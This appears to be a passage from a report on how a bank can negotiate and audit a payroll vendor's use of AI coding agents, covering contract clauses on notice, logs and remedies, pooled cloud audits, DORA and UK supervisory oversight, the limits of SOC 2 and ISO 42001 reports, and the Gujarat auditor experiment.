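> The Vendor shall give the Customer 30 days' written notice before it first uses an AI Agent on the Service, widens an AI Agent's permissions, or removes a step at which a person approves an AI Agent's work. The Vendor shall send the Customer a monthly list of changes to the AI models that its AI Agents use.

The vendor's engineers will say that 30 days is a long time in software development, and that they sometimes need to widen an agent's access during an emergency. The bank can allow emergency changes if the vendor reports them within two working days and reverses them when the emergency ends. The monthly list of models is already a compromise, because customers would soon stop reading a separate notice for each update.

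It is harder to agree on what the bank may do once it has the notice. The payroll vendor probably runs one version of its software for all its customers, so one bank's veto over the agent would bind everyone else, which the vendor cannot reasonably accept. It can more easily accept a clause that lets the bank object, requires the vendor to reply in writing, and lets the bank leave without penalty within 90 days if the reply is unsatisfactory. The vendor might also offer to keep human approval for changes to the deductions code, which would take some engineering time but benefit all its customers.

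**Logs**

> For each change that an AI Agent makes to the Service, the Vendor shall record the time, the account, the AI model and version, the instruction, the change, the tests run and any person who approved it. The Vendor shall keep these records for 24 months, protect them from alteration, and suspend deletion if the Customer reports an error.

The vendor may offer 90 days of logs because that is the default in its tools, but this is too short for payroll. An agent that rounds pension contributions wrongly in January 2027 may go unnoticed until staff receive their annual statements in spring 2028, about 15 months later. If the vendor kept logs for only six months, the minimum the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, the bank would still have no record of the original error to inspect.

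Storage costs and privacy are better objections. A full record of an agent's work includes every file it opened and every intermediate step, so it may contain salaries or another customer's data. The sample clause therefore requires only a short record of each change. Software companies normally keep a history of their code, so the payroll vendor would mostly have to add the model, the instruction and the test results. The two sides could agree to keep the full record for six months and the short one for 24. If the coding tool does not show the exact model version, the vendor can record the model's name and the date, and ask the tool's supplier for the version if something goes wrong.

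**Access to people and records**

> On 15 working days' notice, the Vendor shall let the Customer or its auditor inspect each AI Agent's permissions, settings, logs and test results, and interview the staff who instruct the AI Agent or approve its work. After an error in the Customer's payroll, the notice period is two working days.

Many audit clauses cover only records, but records alone can mislead. A log may show that an engineer approved a change at 16:52 on a Friday, but only the engineer can explain, in an interview, what approval involved and whether anyone expected more than a quick look. The vendor will worry about losing its engineers for a week, so the bank can cap interviews at, say, two days a year and let the vendor choose the times. The bank can also agree to view records under supervision on the vendor's screens instead of receiving copies, under terms that protect the vendor's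 confidential information. The duty to report failures and explain their cause belongs in a separate clause with its own deadlines.

**Subcontractors**

> The Vendor shall use a Subcontractor's AI Agent or AI model on the Service only if the Vendor's contract with the Subcontractor lets the Vendor meet its duties under these clauses. The Vendor is liable to the Customer for a Subcontractor's acts, and for errors of AI models and AI Agents that a Subcontractor supplies, as if they were the Vendor's own.

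The EU already requires more than this for critical functions. Since July 2025, a regulation supplementing DORA has required subcontractors that support such functions to grant the financial firm the same access and audit rights that the direct vendor grants. Like the register's supply chain, the regulation would probably not cover the payroll vendor's software company or model provider.

The payroll vendor can fairly say that it cannot get audit rights over a large model provider whose standard terms it accepted online. If the bank insisted, the vendor would either refuse the clause or sign it and hope that nobody checks. The bank might reasonably ask instead for audit access to the company that runs the coding tool, and accept published documents and notices of changes from the model provider. The FSB acknowledged in its draft that such documents may not explain how a financial firm can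 safely connect the model to its own systems.

The sentence on liability may be worth more to the bank than any access to the model provider, because it gives the payroll vendor a reason to test a new model before relying on it. The vendor will want to cap its liability. A cap of one year's fees, €310,000, would probably cover the cost of correcting 600 payslips, but not the cost of a serious leak of 4,000 people's salaries.

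**Frequency and cost**

> The Customer may audit once a year, and also after an error that affects more than 50 employees, a serious security breach, or a request from its supervisor. Each side pays its own costs, but the Vendor shall pay the reasonable cost of an audit that finds a material breach.

Under DORA, financial firms must decide in advance, based on risk, how often they will audit a technology vendor and what they will examine. If the service is technically complex, they must also check that their auditors have the right skills. Few banks' internal auditors have examined a coding agent, so the bank may need to hire someone who has. Two specialists for a week and a short report might cost €25,000, about 8% of the annual fee. The bank would probably use its annual right only about every third year, unless something went wrong.

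Vendors often ask to charge for the time their staff spend on audits. Five free days a year and a fixed daily rate after that would be fair, provided that the vendor never charges for an audit that follows its own error. DORA requires vendors to help with technology incidents for free or at a price set beforehand, and the bank can propose the same approach for audits.

**Remedies**

> If the Vendor breaches these clauses, the Customer may require a written correction plan within 10 working days, and may require a person to approve every change an AI Agent makes to the Service until the Vendor has corrected the breach. If the breach lasts 30 days, the Customer may withhold 10% of the monthly fee. If it lasts 90 days, or if the Vendor knowingly gave false information about its use of AI Agents, the Customer may terminate without penalty and receive the Service at the current price for up to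 12 months.

The fee reduction comes to less than €2,600 a month, which would not hurt the payroll vendor much, though its finance department would have to account for the shortfall. Vendors often resist a reduction on principle and offer a credit on the next invoice instead, which the bank can accept. The bank should try harder to keep the right to require human approval, because the vendor can switch approval on within a day and reduce the risk immediately. In a shared system, the vendor can limit approval to the deductions code.

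The contract needs the 12 months of continued service because, without them, a bank that terminated for good reason would have nobody to run its payroll the following month.

If the vendor will accept only two of these clauses, the bank should choose notice and logs. It can negotiate a visit after a failure, when the vendor may be eager to repair the relationship, but it cannot recover a log the vendor never kept.

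### Who gets these terms

Signed contracts are mostly confidential, so the evidence of what they contain is indirect. The preamble to DORA, as Hannes Snellman reproduces it, says that financial firms often struggled to negotiate terms that fitted their regulatory duties, and that some could not enforce access or audit rights even when their contracts included them. It also says that vendors often sell the same standardised service to very different customers. The preamble was the legislators' case for the law, so it may be somewhat one-sided, but the standard terms that Mayer Brown and MinterEllison describe fit the same pattern. DORA now requires the missing terms for critical functions, but it can do less about vendors that sign them and then delay or obstruct the audit.

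Cloud customers had similar disputes with their vendors earlier. In *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), the legal scholars Hon, Millard and Walden found that the terms most often disputed included liability, service levels, security and privacy, exit, and the provider's power to change the service without the customer's consent. The last closely resembles the problem AI customers face when a vendor changes a model overnight. The largest cloud companies now offer regulated financial customers standard addenda that include audit rights. Financial regulators had required banks to obtain such rights, and that requirement probably did more to change the cloud companies' position than any single customer's bargaining.

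Being a large customer does not guarantee access either. JPMorgan Chase, one of the world's largest banks, told the FSB in its consultation response that many of the draft's practices assume firms have enough information and technical ability to oversee AI agents, a point it raised about agents from outside suppliers. Small US banks have even less access, and some of their executives want regulators to set the standards for them, as Ni reported. A small bank negotiating alone may do best to ask for the notice clause and the short log, which place little burden on the vendor, and wait to ask for the rest until a larger customer or a regulator has obtained it.

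### Whether the bank could really leave

All these clauses depend partly on the vendor believing that the bank might leave. For the payroll bank, leaving would mean choosing a new vendor, moving 4,000 employees' records, and running both systems for a few paydays. Suppose this takes nine months and costs €400,000. The bank estimates that unreviewed changes by the agent will cost it an average of €40,000 a year in corrections and staff time.

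At the beginning of 2027, the contract has one year left. If the bank started switching immediately, it would avoid the agent's mistakes for only the last three months, saving about €10,000. Switching would cost €400,000, and the vendor knows roughly how much it costs. A threat to terminate mid-contract would therefore not be credible unless the vendor had done something much worse, such as lying about the agent.

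Renewal strengthens the case for switching, but not enough on its own. Over a new five-year contract, the bank could avoid €200,000 in losses by switching, half of what the switch would cost. If a rival vendor also charged €50,000 less a year, the total benefit would rise to €450,000, which would exceed the cost. The audit clauses can decide the matter only when the bank already has other reasons to consider leaving. The rival would probably use coding agents too, so the bank would be choosing it for better disclosure and controls, and would have to check that these were real.

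If the vendor earns a 25% profit on the €310,000 fee, five more years are worth €387,500 to it. At a cost of €20,000 a year, or €100,000 in total, the vendor should accept the clauses if it thinks refusing carries more than about a 26% chance of losing the renewal. It does not know the bank's estimates and may well overrate this risk, particularly if the bank has asked two rivals for quotes. The bank has to begin by the end of March 2027, nine months before the contract expires, because after that it could not switch in time without paying for an extension.

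DORA makes the threat to leave a vendor more credible for critical functions, because firms must identify alternatives and write and test exit plans. These plans are useful in negotiations, though many banks see them as preparation for a vendor's collapse. DORA does not require an exit plan for the payroll service if the bank classes it as non-critical, but a monthly export of payroll records in a format other vendors can read would still shorten a later move.

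Some systems can't realistically be replaced quickly, even with planning. DORA tells firms to consider, before they sign a contract for a critical function, whether they could easily replace the vendor. Firms often depend on outside AI in their most important systems. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

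A vendor that grants one bank a visit can also expect similar requests from its other customers. It can build a log once and provide it to all of them with little extra work, but each visit takes up its engineers' time again. If 100 customers each used their five free days a year, the vendor would lose 500 working days, the work of more than two full-time engineers. A vendor that readily agrees to keep logs may therefore still refuse individual visits, even to a customer it badly wants to keep.

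## Auditing jointly with other customers or through a supervisor

A vendor that would refuse many separate visits may accept a single visit on behalf of all its customers. Customers can arrange this by pooling their audit rights, or a public supervisor can inspect the vendor directly. Large cloud companies are now subject to both pooled audits and direct inspection, but the payroll vendor is subject to neither.

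Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) in June 2017. It wanted to move regulated work to the cloud, which required it to have and use an unrestricted audit right. In HashiCorp's *Agile with Compliance*, a speaker from the exchange recalls that when it first approached an American cloud company, a full audit was "not compatible with their culture." The exchange was also too small to audit a company like Microsoft alone.

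Cloud companies had a fair objection to individual audits. "A constant stream of people walking through our premises presents security risks," an Amazon Web Services manager said in *Heads in the cloud*, a Risk.net article. A group of customers completed its first joint audit of Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2018 and had more than 50 members by 2022, according to Deutsche Börse. The Dutch banking association (NVB) had been too pessimistic about whether customers could organise themselves. In its *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, it told the European Banking Authority that single banks lacked the bargaining power to get access, and it rated pooled audits less realistic than relying on certificates.

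### How a pooled audit runs

*Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018) describes the joint audit procedure that Deutsche Börse and its partners designed. Any regulated financial firm may join an audit if it is a customer of the cloud company and its own contract grants unrestricted audit rights. The firm must supply at least one auditor and one legal contact, and it pays its own costs. It may bring in outside specialists under its own direction, but the group does not hire an audit firm on behalf of all members, so each member remains responsible for its own audit.

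Members sign a general collaboration agreement, and the firms taking part in a particular audit sign a second agreement on its scope and staffing. The cloud company then waives its confidentiality terms among the participants, because two banks that had each promised AWS secrecy could not otherwise discuss it with each other.

The auditors set the scope using the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The current version has about 200 controls in 17 domains, too many to test thoroughly in one audit, so the group agrees on the most severe risks, selects matching domains, and applies them to particular services and regions. For the 2023 audit of AWS, the group selected domains including access management, change control, logging and encryption. The auditors looked at individual services, such as Amazon's rented servers,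 in regions where European banks run their systems, such as Frankfurt. After setting the scope, the group sends the cloud company a formal letter with the detailed scope, the timing, the participants and a first request for documents.

Auditors have done the fieldwork remotely, on site, or as a mix of the two. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) describes how 39 institutions audited Google's cloud over about six months in 2020, during the pandemic, without visiting it. The auditors inspected documents and samples on shared drives and interviewed Google's specialists by video. A Commerzbank audit manager quoted there considered this enough to "reasonably satisfy" the members' individual risk assessments. The 2022 audit of AWS combined remote work with visits to Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt. In 2024 the auditors did everything on site, at one location in Europe and one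 in North America.

Auditors could probably audit AI agents well remotely, because an agent's permissions and logs exist only as data. They still need to visit a building to check its locks. Interviews with engineers also work less well by video, because engineers may speak more freely over lunch about how carefully they read an agent's changes.

After the fieldwork, the auditors write up their observations, and the cloud provider checks the facts before receiving the final report. Every participant can see all the evidence and decides for itself how much each weakness matters. A bank that keeps only marketing material with the provider may accept a weakness that a bank running its payments there cannot. The group or a single member can press the provider to fix a weakness. Girg and Bahnemann's procedure includes no joint verdict and no common deadline for fixes, so a member that cares about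 a minor weakness may have to pursue it alone.

Only the participants in a joint audit and their regulators receive the results. If a bank's payroll vendor runs its software on AWS, the bank may depend on controls that a group of AWS customers has examined, but it cannot read the report unless it joined that audit. To join, the bank needs its own contract with AWS; its contract with the payroll vendor is not enough.

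In London, the accounting firm Grant Thornton and a member of the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists (WCIT), a City of London guild, developed a younger group, the Cloud Pooled Audit Group, in 2019. At Chartered IIA's *Heads of Internal Audit Virtual Forum* (2024), Grant Thornton told senior auditors that a pilot with Google had covered the planned scope at significantly lower cost than separate audits. WCIT (2025) announced in January 2025 that the group had completed its first audit, on behalf of UK and global banks, and had begun preparing more, but the announcement included no findings. The London group relies much more on one accounting firm, which should make it easier for a bank with few technology auditors to take part but also makes each bank more dependent on that firm's judgement.

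### AI agents in the published accounts

No pooled audit on record has examined a cloud provider's own use of AI agents. The most recent detailed account covers the 2024 audit of AWS, which ran from February to December. Its scope included change management, staff with privileged access and the governance of suppliers, so the auditors may well have come across the work of a coding agent, but the published description contains nothing about one. AWS has announced the start of the 2025 audit but not its scope.

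The choice of catalogue may be part of the reason. The Cloud Security Alliance puts its AI controls in a separate AI Controls Matrix, with its own questionnaire for vendors. Auditors who work from the cloud matrix would examine an agent only under a general subject such as change control. They might pick 25 recent changes and check that someone tested and approved each one, without asking whether a person or an agent wrote them. The group could borrow controls from the AI matrix for its next audit, and banks that worry about agents should propose this when the members rank their risks.

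The public accounts are a poor guide to what the auditors found. The audited companies wrote most of them, and AWS's posts quote the auditors' thanks. The accounts leave out the number and seriousness of the weaknesses found, whether the company refused any request, and whether it had corrected the previous year's faults. In 2022 the auditors praised AWS's security team for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information", which suggests that other parts of the company were slow to respond.

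The auditors have their own reasons to be discreet. Girg and Bahnemann present the group as a way to enable cloud adoption, and its members need a completed audit to satisfy their regulators, so they would gain little from a public dispute. They have also promised confidentiality. The main account by auditors themselves is IT Auditor's *Pooled audits on cloud service providers* (2020), a two-part article about audits at two cloud providers in 2018 and 2019, years before vendors began giving AI agents access to live systems.

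### What pooling saves

Suppose 40 banks use the same vendor. Each separate audit costs the bank €60,000 and takes up €30,000 of the vendor's staff time. A pooled audit is more thorough and costs €400,000, plus €60,000 of the vendor's staff time and €5,000 per bank for meetings and contracts.

| | Forty separate audits | One pooled audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audit work | €2,400,000 | €400,000 |
| Vendor's staff time | €1,200,000 | €60,000 |
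| Coordination | none | €200,000 |
| Total | €3,600,000 | €660,000 |

Each bank pays €15,000 instead of €60,000, a saving of 75%. The vendor's cost falls by 95%, which gives a bank a strong argument in negotiations. On these figures, pooling is cheaper for the banks once eight of them take part, so it can be worthwhile with far fewer than 40 members. Deutsche Börse joined with eight other institutions when it prepared to audit Google's cloud.

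The example assumes that one audit covers every bank's questions. In their own illustration, Girg and Bahnemann more cautiously assume that four-fifths of two customers' audits overlap, which cuts the vendor's effort from 200 units to 120. If each of the 40 banks still had to do a fifth of its own audit, the extra work would cost the banks and the vendor €720,000. The total would be €1.38 million, about double the pooled figure but still far below the cost of separate audits.

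In practice, few of the 40 banks would pay for a separate audit. A small bank is more likely to read the vendor's certificates and leave its audit right unused. Pooling costs such a bank an extra €15,000 and gives it an audit it would not otherwise have had.

The payroll bank could try the same on a smaller scale. If ten customers shared a two-week audit of the coding agent for €50,000, each would pay €5,000 plus some coordination costs, instead of about €25,000 for its own one-week audit. The vendor's engineers would spend two weeks with auditors instead of the ten weeks that separate audits would take. The bank does not know who the other customers are, so it would have to ask the vendor to pass on an invitation. The bank's contract should also let its auditors work jointly with other customers' auditors and share what they find. A furniture maker that uses the same payroll software may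 be glad to take part, even though no regulator requires it to.

### Whether joint audits change the vendor's behaviour

Lower costs matter mainly if they lead to better work by the vendor. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, 2018) examines this with a mathematical model designed with factories in mind. The model is partly a way to judge two joint inspection schemes that Western clothing companies set up after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013.

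One supplier sells a unit to each of two identical buyers at a fixed price. The supplier chooses *x*, the probability that it complies with the safety rules, and each buyer chooses *z*, the probability that its audit would detect a breach. They choose without seeing each other's decisions. Compliance costs the supplier γ*x*², and an audit costs the buyer α*z*², so each increase in effort costs more than the last. A buyer that detects a breach refuses to pay the wholesale price *w*, and the supplier also loses goodwill worth *g*. A buyer that misses a breach earns its profit margin *m* but expects damage *d* from public exposure. The model assumes that *d* is larger than the buyer's margin and *g* larger than the supplier's, so both sides have a reason to care about breaches.

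If the buyers audit separately, the probability of compliance works out as

*x* = *r*(*d* − *m*) / (α + *r*(*d* − *m*)), where *r* = (*w* + *g*) / 2γ.

The quantity *r* measures how much the supplier gains from complying, relative to what compliance costs. If the buyers commission one joint audit, split its cost and both reject the supplier when it fails, *r* becomes 2*r* in this formula. Halving the audit cost α would have the same effect. The buyers can afford a more thorough audit, and the supplier responds by complying more.

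Caro and colleagues also consider a case where two buyers audit separately but share their reports, and both reject the supplier if either finds a breach. The results below use one set of values from the paper's graphs (*w* = 900, a retail price of 1,800, *d* = *g* = 1,000, γ = 800, no production cost), with α = 100.

| | Separate audits | Exchanged reports | Joint audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one audit detects a breach | 23% | 15% | 30% |
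| Chance that the supplier complies | 54% | 65% | 70% |
| Each buyer's profit | 448 | 559 | 608 |
| Supplier's profit | 1,167 | 1,097 | 1,070 |

Under a joint audit, each buyer gains 160 and the supplier loses 97, so the buyers could compensate the supplier and still gain. The paper proves that such a payment always exists if the damage *d* exceeds the compliance cost γ. A group of banks could do this by paying for the vendor's staff time during the audit.

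Exchanging reports works less reliably. If auditing is cheap and compliance is expensive, each buyer leaves the work to the other, and the vendor complies less. With γ at 1,500 and α at 5, compliance falls from 93% under separate audits to 91% with exchanged reports. The effect is small in this example, but banks that only exchange their separate audit reports cannot assume that the vendor will be more careful as a result. In the model, a joint audit always does better than separate audits or exchanged reports.

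The model leaves out much of what makes vendors' AI agents hard to audit, because its supplier cannot refuse an audit or conceal anything. Caro and colleagues cite earlier work by Plambeck and Taylor in which a supplier can hide evidence, and a buyer's efforts may lead the supplier to cause more harm. A payroll vendor could easily leave an agent's account off the list it gives auditors.

The model's assumption about the penalty fits software least well. A clothing company can move an order to another factory, but switching payroll vendors is too expensive for most customers to do over one badly supervised agent, so a failed audit would probably cost the vendor much less than its profit margin. The cloud audit group has no collective penalty, since each member judges the findings for itself. Pooling should still make audits more thorough, because it makes them cheaper, but the vendor's response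 is likely to be weaker than the model predicts.

### Competition law, free riders and slow cycles

The customers could strengthen the penalty by agreeing to act together, but many of them are competitors, and EU law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Sharing the cost of a security inspection should raise few concerns. The legal risk grows if the banks compare the prices they pay or agree that they will all drop a vendor that fails. They can avoid most of this risk if each bank draws its own conclusions. Banks that set up a new group should have a lawyer check its agreement before the first meeting.

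Customers can free ride by withdrawing before the audit and hoping to hear the results informally. If ten of the 40 banks in the cost example did this, the other 30 would each pay about €18,300 instead of €15,000. The group's rule that only participants see the results removes this temptation, but it also keeps useful findings from smaller customers. Members can also attend without doing much work. In its 2017 pilot at AWS, the group distinguished "crew members", who did the fieldwork, from "passengers", who only helped to develop the concept and agree the broad scope. It admitted only crew members to the Azure audit. DiMaria, Bako and Pfeiffer recommend in *Pooled audits* that participants also agree on compensation that reflects the collective effort, which would help a bank that lends the group its two best specialists.

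A pooled audit covers only the controls that all the customers share. AWS notes in its account of the 2022 audit that customers' own auditors must still assess what the customers build with its services. A pooled audit could cover the payroll vendor's coding agent, because the agent edits one program for everyone, but it may not cover the payslip assistant. If the bank lets the assistant correct account details and other customers have switched that function off, the bank will have to examine that setting itself. A larger group may also have other priorities, and 40 banks could reasonably put encryption ahead of AI agents.

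Reaching agreement also takes time. The group decided in November 2017 to audit Microsoft, invited participants in December and held its first workshop on 1 February 2018. It planned to finish in about July, depending on progress with the contracts. The London group took about five years from its first plans to its first completed audit.

AI agents change much faster than that. If the payroll vendor's engineers adjusted their agent's permissions every week, the permissions would change more than 40 times during an audit that ran from February to December. An annual audit can test whether the vendor has a sound rule for approving such changes and follows it, but it will provide little evidence of the agent's permissions on the day of a failure. A group could ask for a short quarterly update, such as the current list of agents and their permissions, which would take the vendor little work after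 the first one. However, an agent might still gain and lose a dangerous permission between updates.

### Direct oversight by supervisors

Supervisors also pool audits when they inspect a vendor on behalf of a whole industry, and they have powers that no customer could negotiate. In the EU, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and financial markets, do this for the vendors they consider critical. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they chose these vendors by starting from the DORA registers, then working with national authorities to assess how far firms relied on each vendor for important functions and how easily they could replace it. They also heard the vendors' objections. The list of 19 vendors, published on 18 November 2025, includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well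 as data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

According to the consultancy iason, the supervisors' tools include annual risk assessments, formal requests for information, investigations, on-site inspections and recommendations. DORA lets them impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, on a provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection. They have less power to make a provider follow their recommendations. The provider has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation or explain why not, and the supervisors can name a provider that gives no adequate reason. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. The authorities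 will probably avoid ordering firms to leave one of the largest clouds, because that would disrupt the banks the order was meant to protect.

The authorities published a guide to their oversight only in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *‘DORA’*. PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that the European Banking Authority became lead overseer for all 19 providers. By the end of 2025 the authorities had set up joint examination teams and drafted plans for 2026, the first year in which the providers pay oversight fees. When they announced the list, the authorities promised to examine how the providers manage risk but did not mention AI agents. It would be hard to examine how a provider controls changes to its systems without covering AI agents, but the supervisors have not publicly committed to examining those controls.

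The UK reached the same stage on 13 July 2026, when companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups became "critical third parties", according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee these companies and can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. Their remit covers only the resilience of the services that these companies supply to the financial sector. It would include a provider whose coding agent caused an outage at British banks, but probably not one whose agent produced slightly wrong invoices.

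Neither the European nor the British list includes a company that mainly develops AI models. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) reports that a committee of the UK Parliament recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers. After the July decision, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the government might one day need to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury intends to designate only a small number of companies. Since Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to AI models, supervisors could already examine some of the supply chain through them.

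Customers see little of what supervisors find. DORA requires national authorities to inform financial firms of the risks that supervisors identify in their recommendations, and firms must take these into account. It does not give firms the evidence or the examination report. A bank may therefore learn that a provider has a weakness in how it manages changes without learning whether an agent was involved. In the UK, the overseen companies must communicate openly and promptly with the firms that rely on them, particularly during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). This duty may prove more useful to customers than the inspections, because it applies during incidents, when a bank needs to know whether its own service is affected.

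The Treasury has told Parliament, in a letter that HSF Kramer quotes, that designation does not imply "any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a provider's services. A vendor's sales team may still present it as an endorsement, but a bank should not accept it in place of answers about the vendor's agents. The payroll vendor will almost certainly never be large enough for either list. If its software runs on a designated cloud, supervisors may examine the servers that run the payroll system, but the vendor's customers are left to check the agent that edits the deductions code.

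## Relying on certificates and reports that the vendor pays for

Most of the payroll vendor's customers will never audit it, alone or jointly. They will ask for its latest certificate or assurance report and file a copy. The vendor hires the auditor, pays the fee and decides which parts of its business the auditor examines. A careful auditor can still do useful work, and a furniture maker with twelve employees has no other affordable way to get an outside check on its payroll software.

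### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others. A payroll company can therefore leave out processing integrity, the category that matters most for payslips because it covers whether a system's calculations are complete and accurate. The company can also limit the audit to part of its business, because the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) can apply to a whole company, one division, one function or one type of information.

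The vendor describes its own system and signs an assertion that the description is fair and the controls suitable. The auditor then gives an opinion on both, as the Journal of Accountancy explained when the AICPA introduced these reports in 2011. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, usually six months or more, according to the compliance software company TrustCloud. If the payroll vendor has a Type 1 report dated 1 March, the bank knows that a rule on approving changes existed that day, but not whether anyone followed it afterwards.

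Payroll companies often have a SOC 1 report as well, which covers controls that affect customers' financial statements. The bank should ask for it, since it is more likely than a SOC 2 report to cover how the vendor calculates deductions.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and make named people responsible for them. A certification body audits the company, issues a three-year certificate and makes a shorter check each year. The standard applies to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so the payroll vendor could include its coding agent. But the vendor decides what the certificate covers, and it may prefer to certify only the payslip assistant, which it advertises. Customers usually receive the certificate but not the auditor's findings. The bank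 can also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's controls and the vendor's reasons for leaving any out.

A SOC 2 auditor has no particular duty to look for AI agents. Auditors apply the same criteria to AI-enabled systems as to any others, according to Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits*. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, the criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised the accompanying notes in 2022. Coding agents were not yet in wide use at that time.

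### Reading the payroll vendor's report

Suppose the vendor sends the bank a Type 2 report for the year to 31 March 2026. The vendor let its coding agent release minor changes on 14 April, two weeks after that period ended. Vendors often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which their own management confirms that nothing important has changed, but no auditor checks the letter. The next report will probably arrive in May or June 2027, after the bank has had to decide whether to look for another vendor.

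That report could cover a full year of the agent's work and still contain nothing about it.

| Part of the report | What it might contain | What the bank should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The payroll application and its live servers; security, availability and confidentiality | Did the auditor examine the system where the agent writes code? Why is processing integrity missing? |
| Subcontractors | The data centre, excluded from the audit | Who supplies the coding tool and its model? |
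| Change control | "An engineer approves major changes." The auditor tested 25 and found no exceptions | How many changes went live without approval? |
| Customer's duties | The customer checks payroll totals before each payday | Would this check catch a small error in many payslips? |

The auditor in this example did nothing wrong, and the vendor followed its own rule, which requires approval only for major changes. If the vendor released 1,200 changes in the year and classed 200 of them as major, the auditor drew the 25 from those 200. The other 1,000, including everything the agent released alone, could not have been selected.

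Even a wider sample could miss violations. If the rule covered all 1,200 changes and 12 of them skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of the 12 only about 22% of the time.

Vendors commonly use the "carve-out method" for subcontractors. Openlane's *Audit Principles and Concepts* explains that the report then describes the subcontractor's service, but the audit does not cover its controls. The bank can ask for the data centre's own report. The vendor's report may not mention the coding tool's supplier or the model provider, because the vendor only has to describe subcontractors whose controls it depends on to keep its promises to customers.

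The auditor's opinion assumes that customers carry out the duties listed for them, though the list is easy to skip. If the agent deducts €9 too much from each of 600 payslips, the total is wrong by €5,400, or 0.03% of a monthly payroll of €16 million. The employee who checks the total will almost certainly approve it, and the vendor can then say that the bank failed to carry out its duties.

KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises customers to be wary when the auditor mostly asked staff questions or tested a control only once. In its most useful example, a setting stops unreviewed code from going live. A weak auditor checks only that the setting is on, while a good one checks whether anyone turned it off during the year. KPMG sells these audits and gains if buyers distrust cheaper firms, but the bank can follow the advice without hiring KPMG.

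An "exception" is a test in which a control failed. The bank should read the exceptions even when the auditor's overall opinion is unqualified, or "clean." According to Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, a 2024 benchmark study found reports with numerous exceptions and unqualified opinions, and auditors don't have to explain why they left an opinion unqualified. A report with two well-explained exceptions may be more informative than one with none.

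The vendor's power to set the scope can also help the bank. A customer that cannot get its own audit can ask the vendor to add a control for next year, such as "a person approves every change an AI agent makes to pay calculations", and to have the vendor's auditor test it. The vendor already pays for the audit, so one more control adds little to the bill, and every customer benefits.

### The Gujarat experiment

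Reading the report closely helps only if the auditor reported honestly. The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

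Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than a proper audit would have cost.
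- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to make such a false report. Some firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the improvement came only from the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

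The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with almost all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator seldom closed a plant for a small violation but often did for a very large one, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an accurate report. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the result. The researchers had good reasons to believe these readings were real, but when they capped them, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

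The experiment changed all four things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and her co-authors also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors and that auditors and re-checkers might collude over a longer period.

The incentive problem probably carries over to audits of AI agents. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, a SOC 2 auditor wants the client to come back next year and competes with firms that may charge less and ask fewer questions. The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over. Accountants who certify large companies have reputations to protect, although Duflo and colleagues note that reputation alone has not kept American auditing reliable. A second engineer can also check a pollution audit by measuring again ten days later, whereas judging whether someone was careful in approving an agent's change is subjective, and two honest auditors could disagree.

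The pollution result depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Nobody has that power over the payroll vendor, and its customers may stay even after a bad report.

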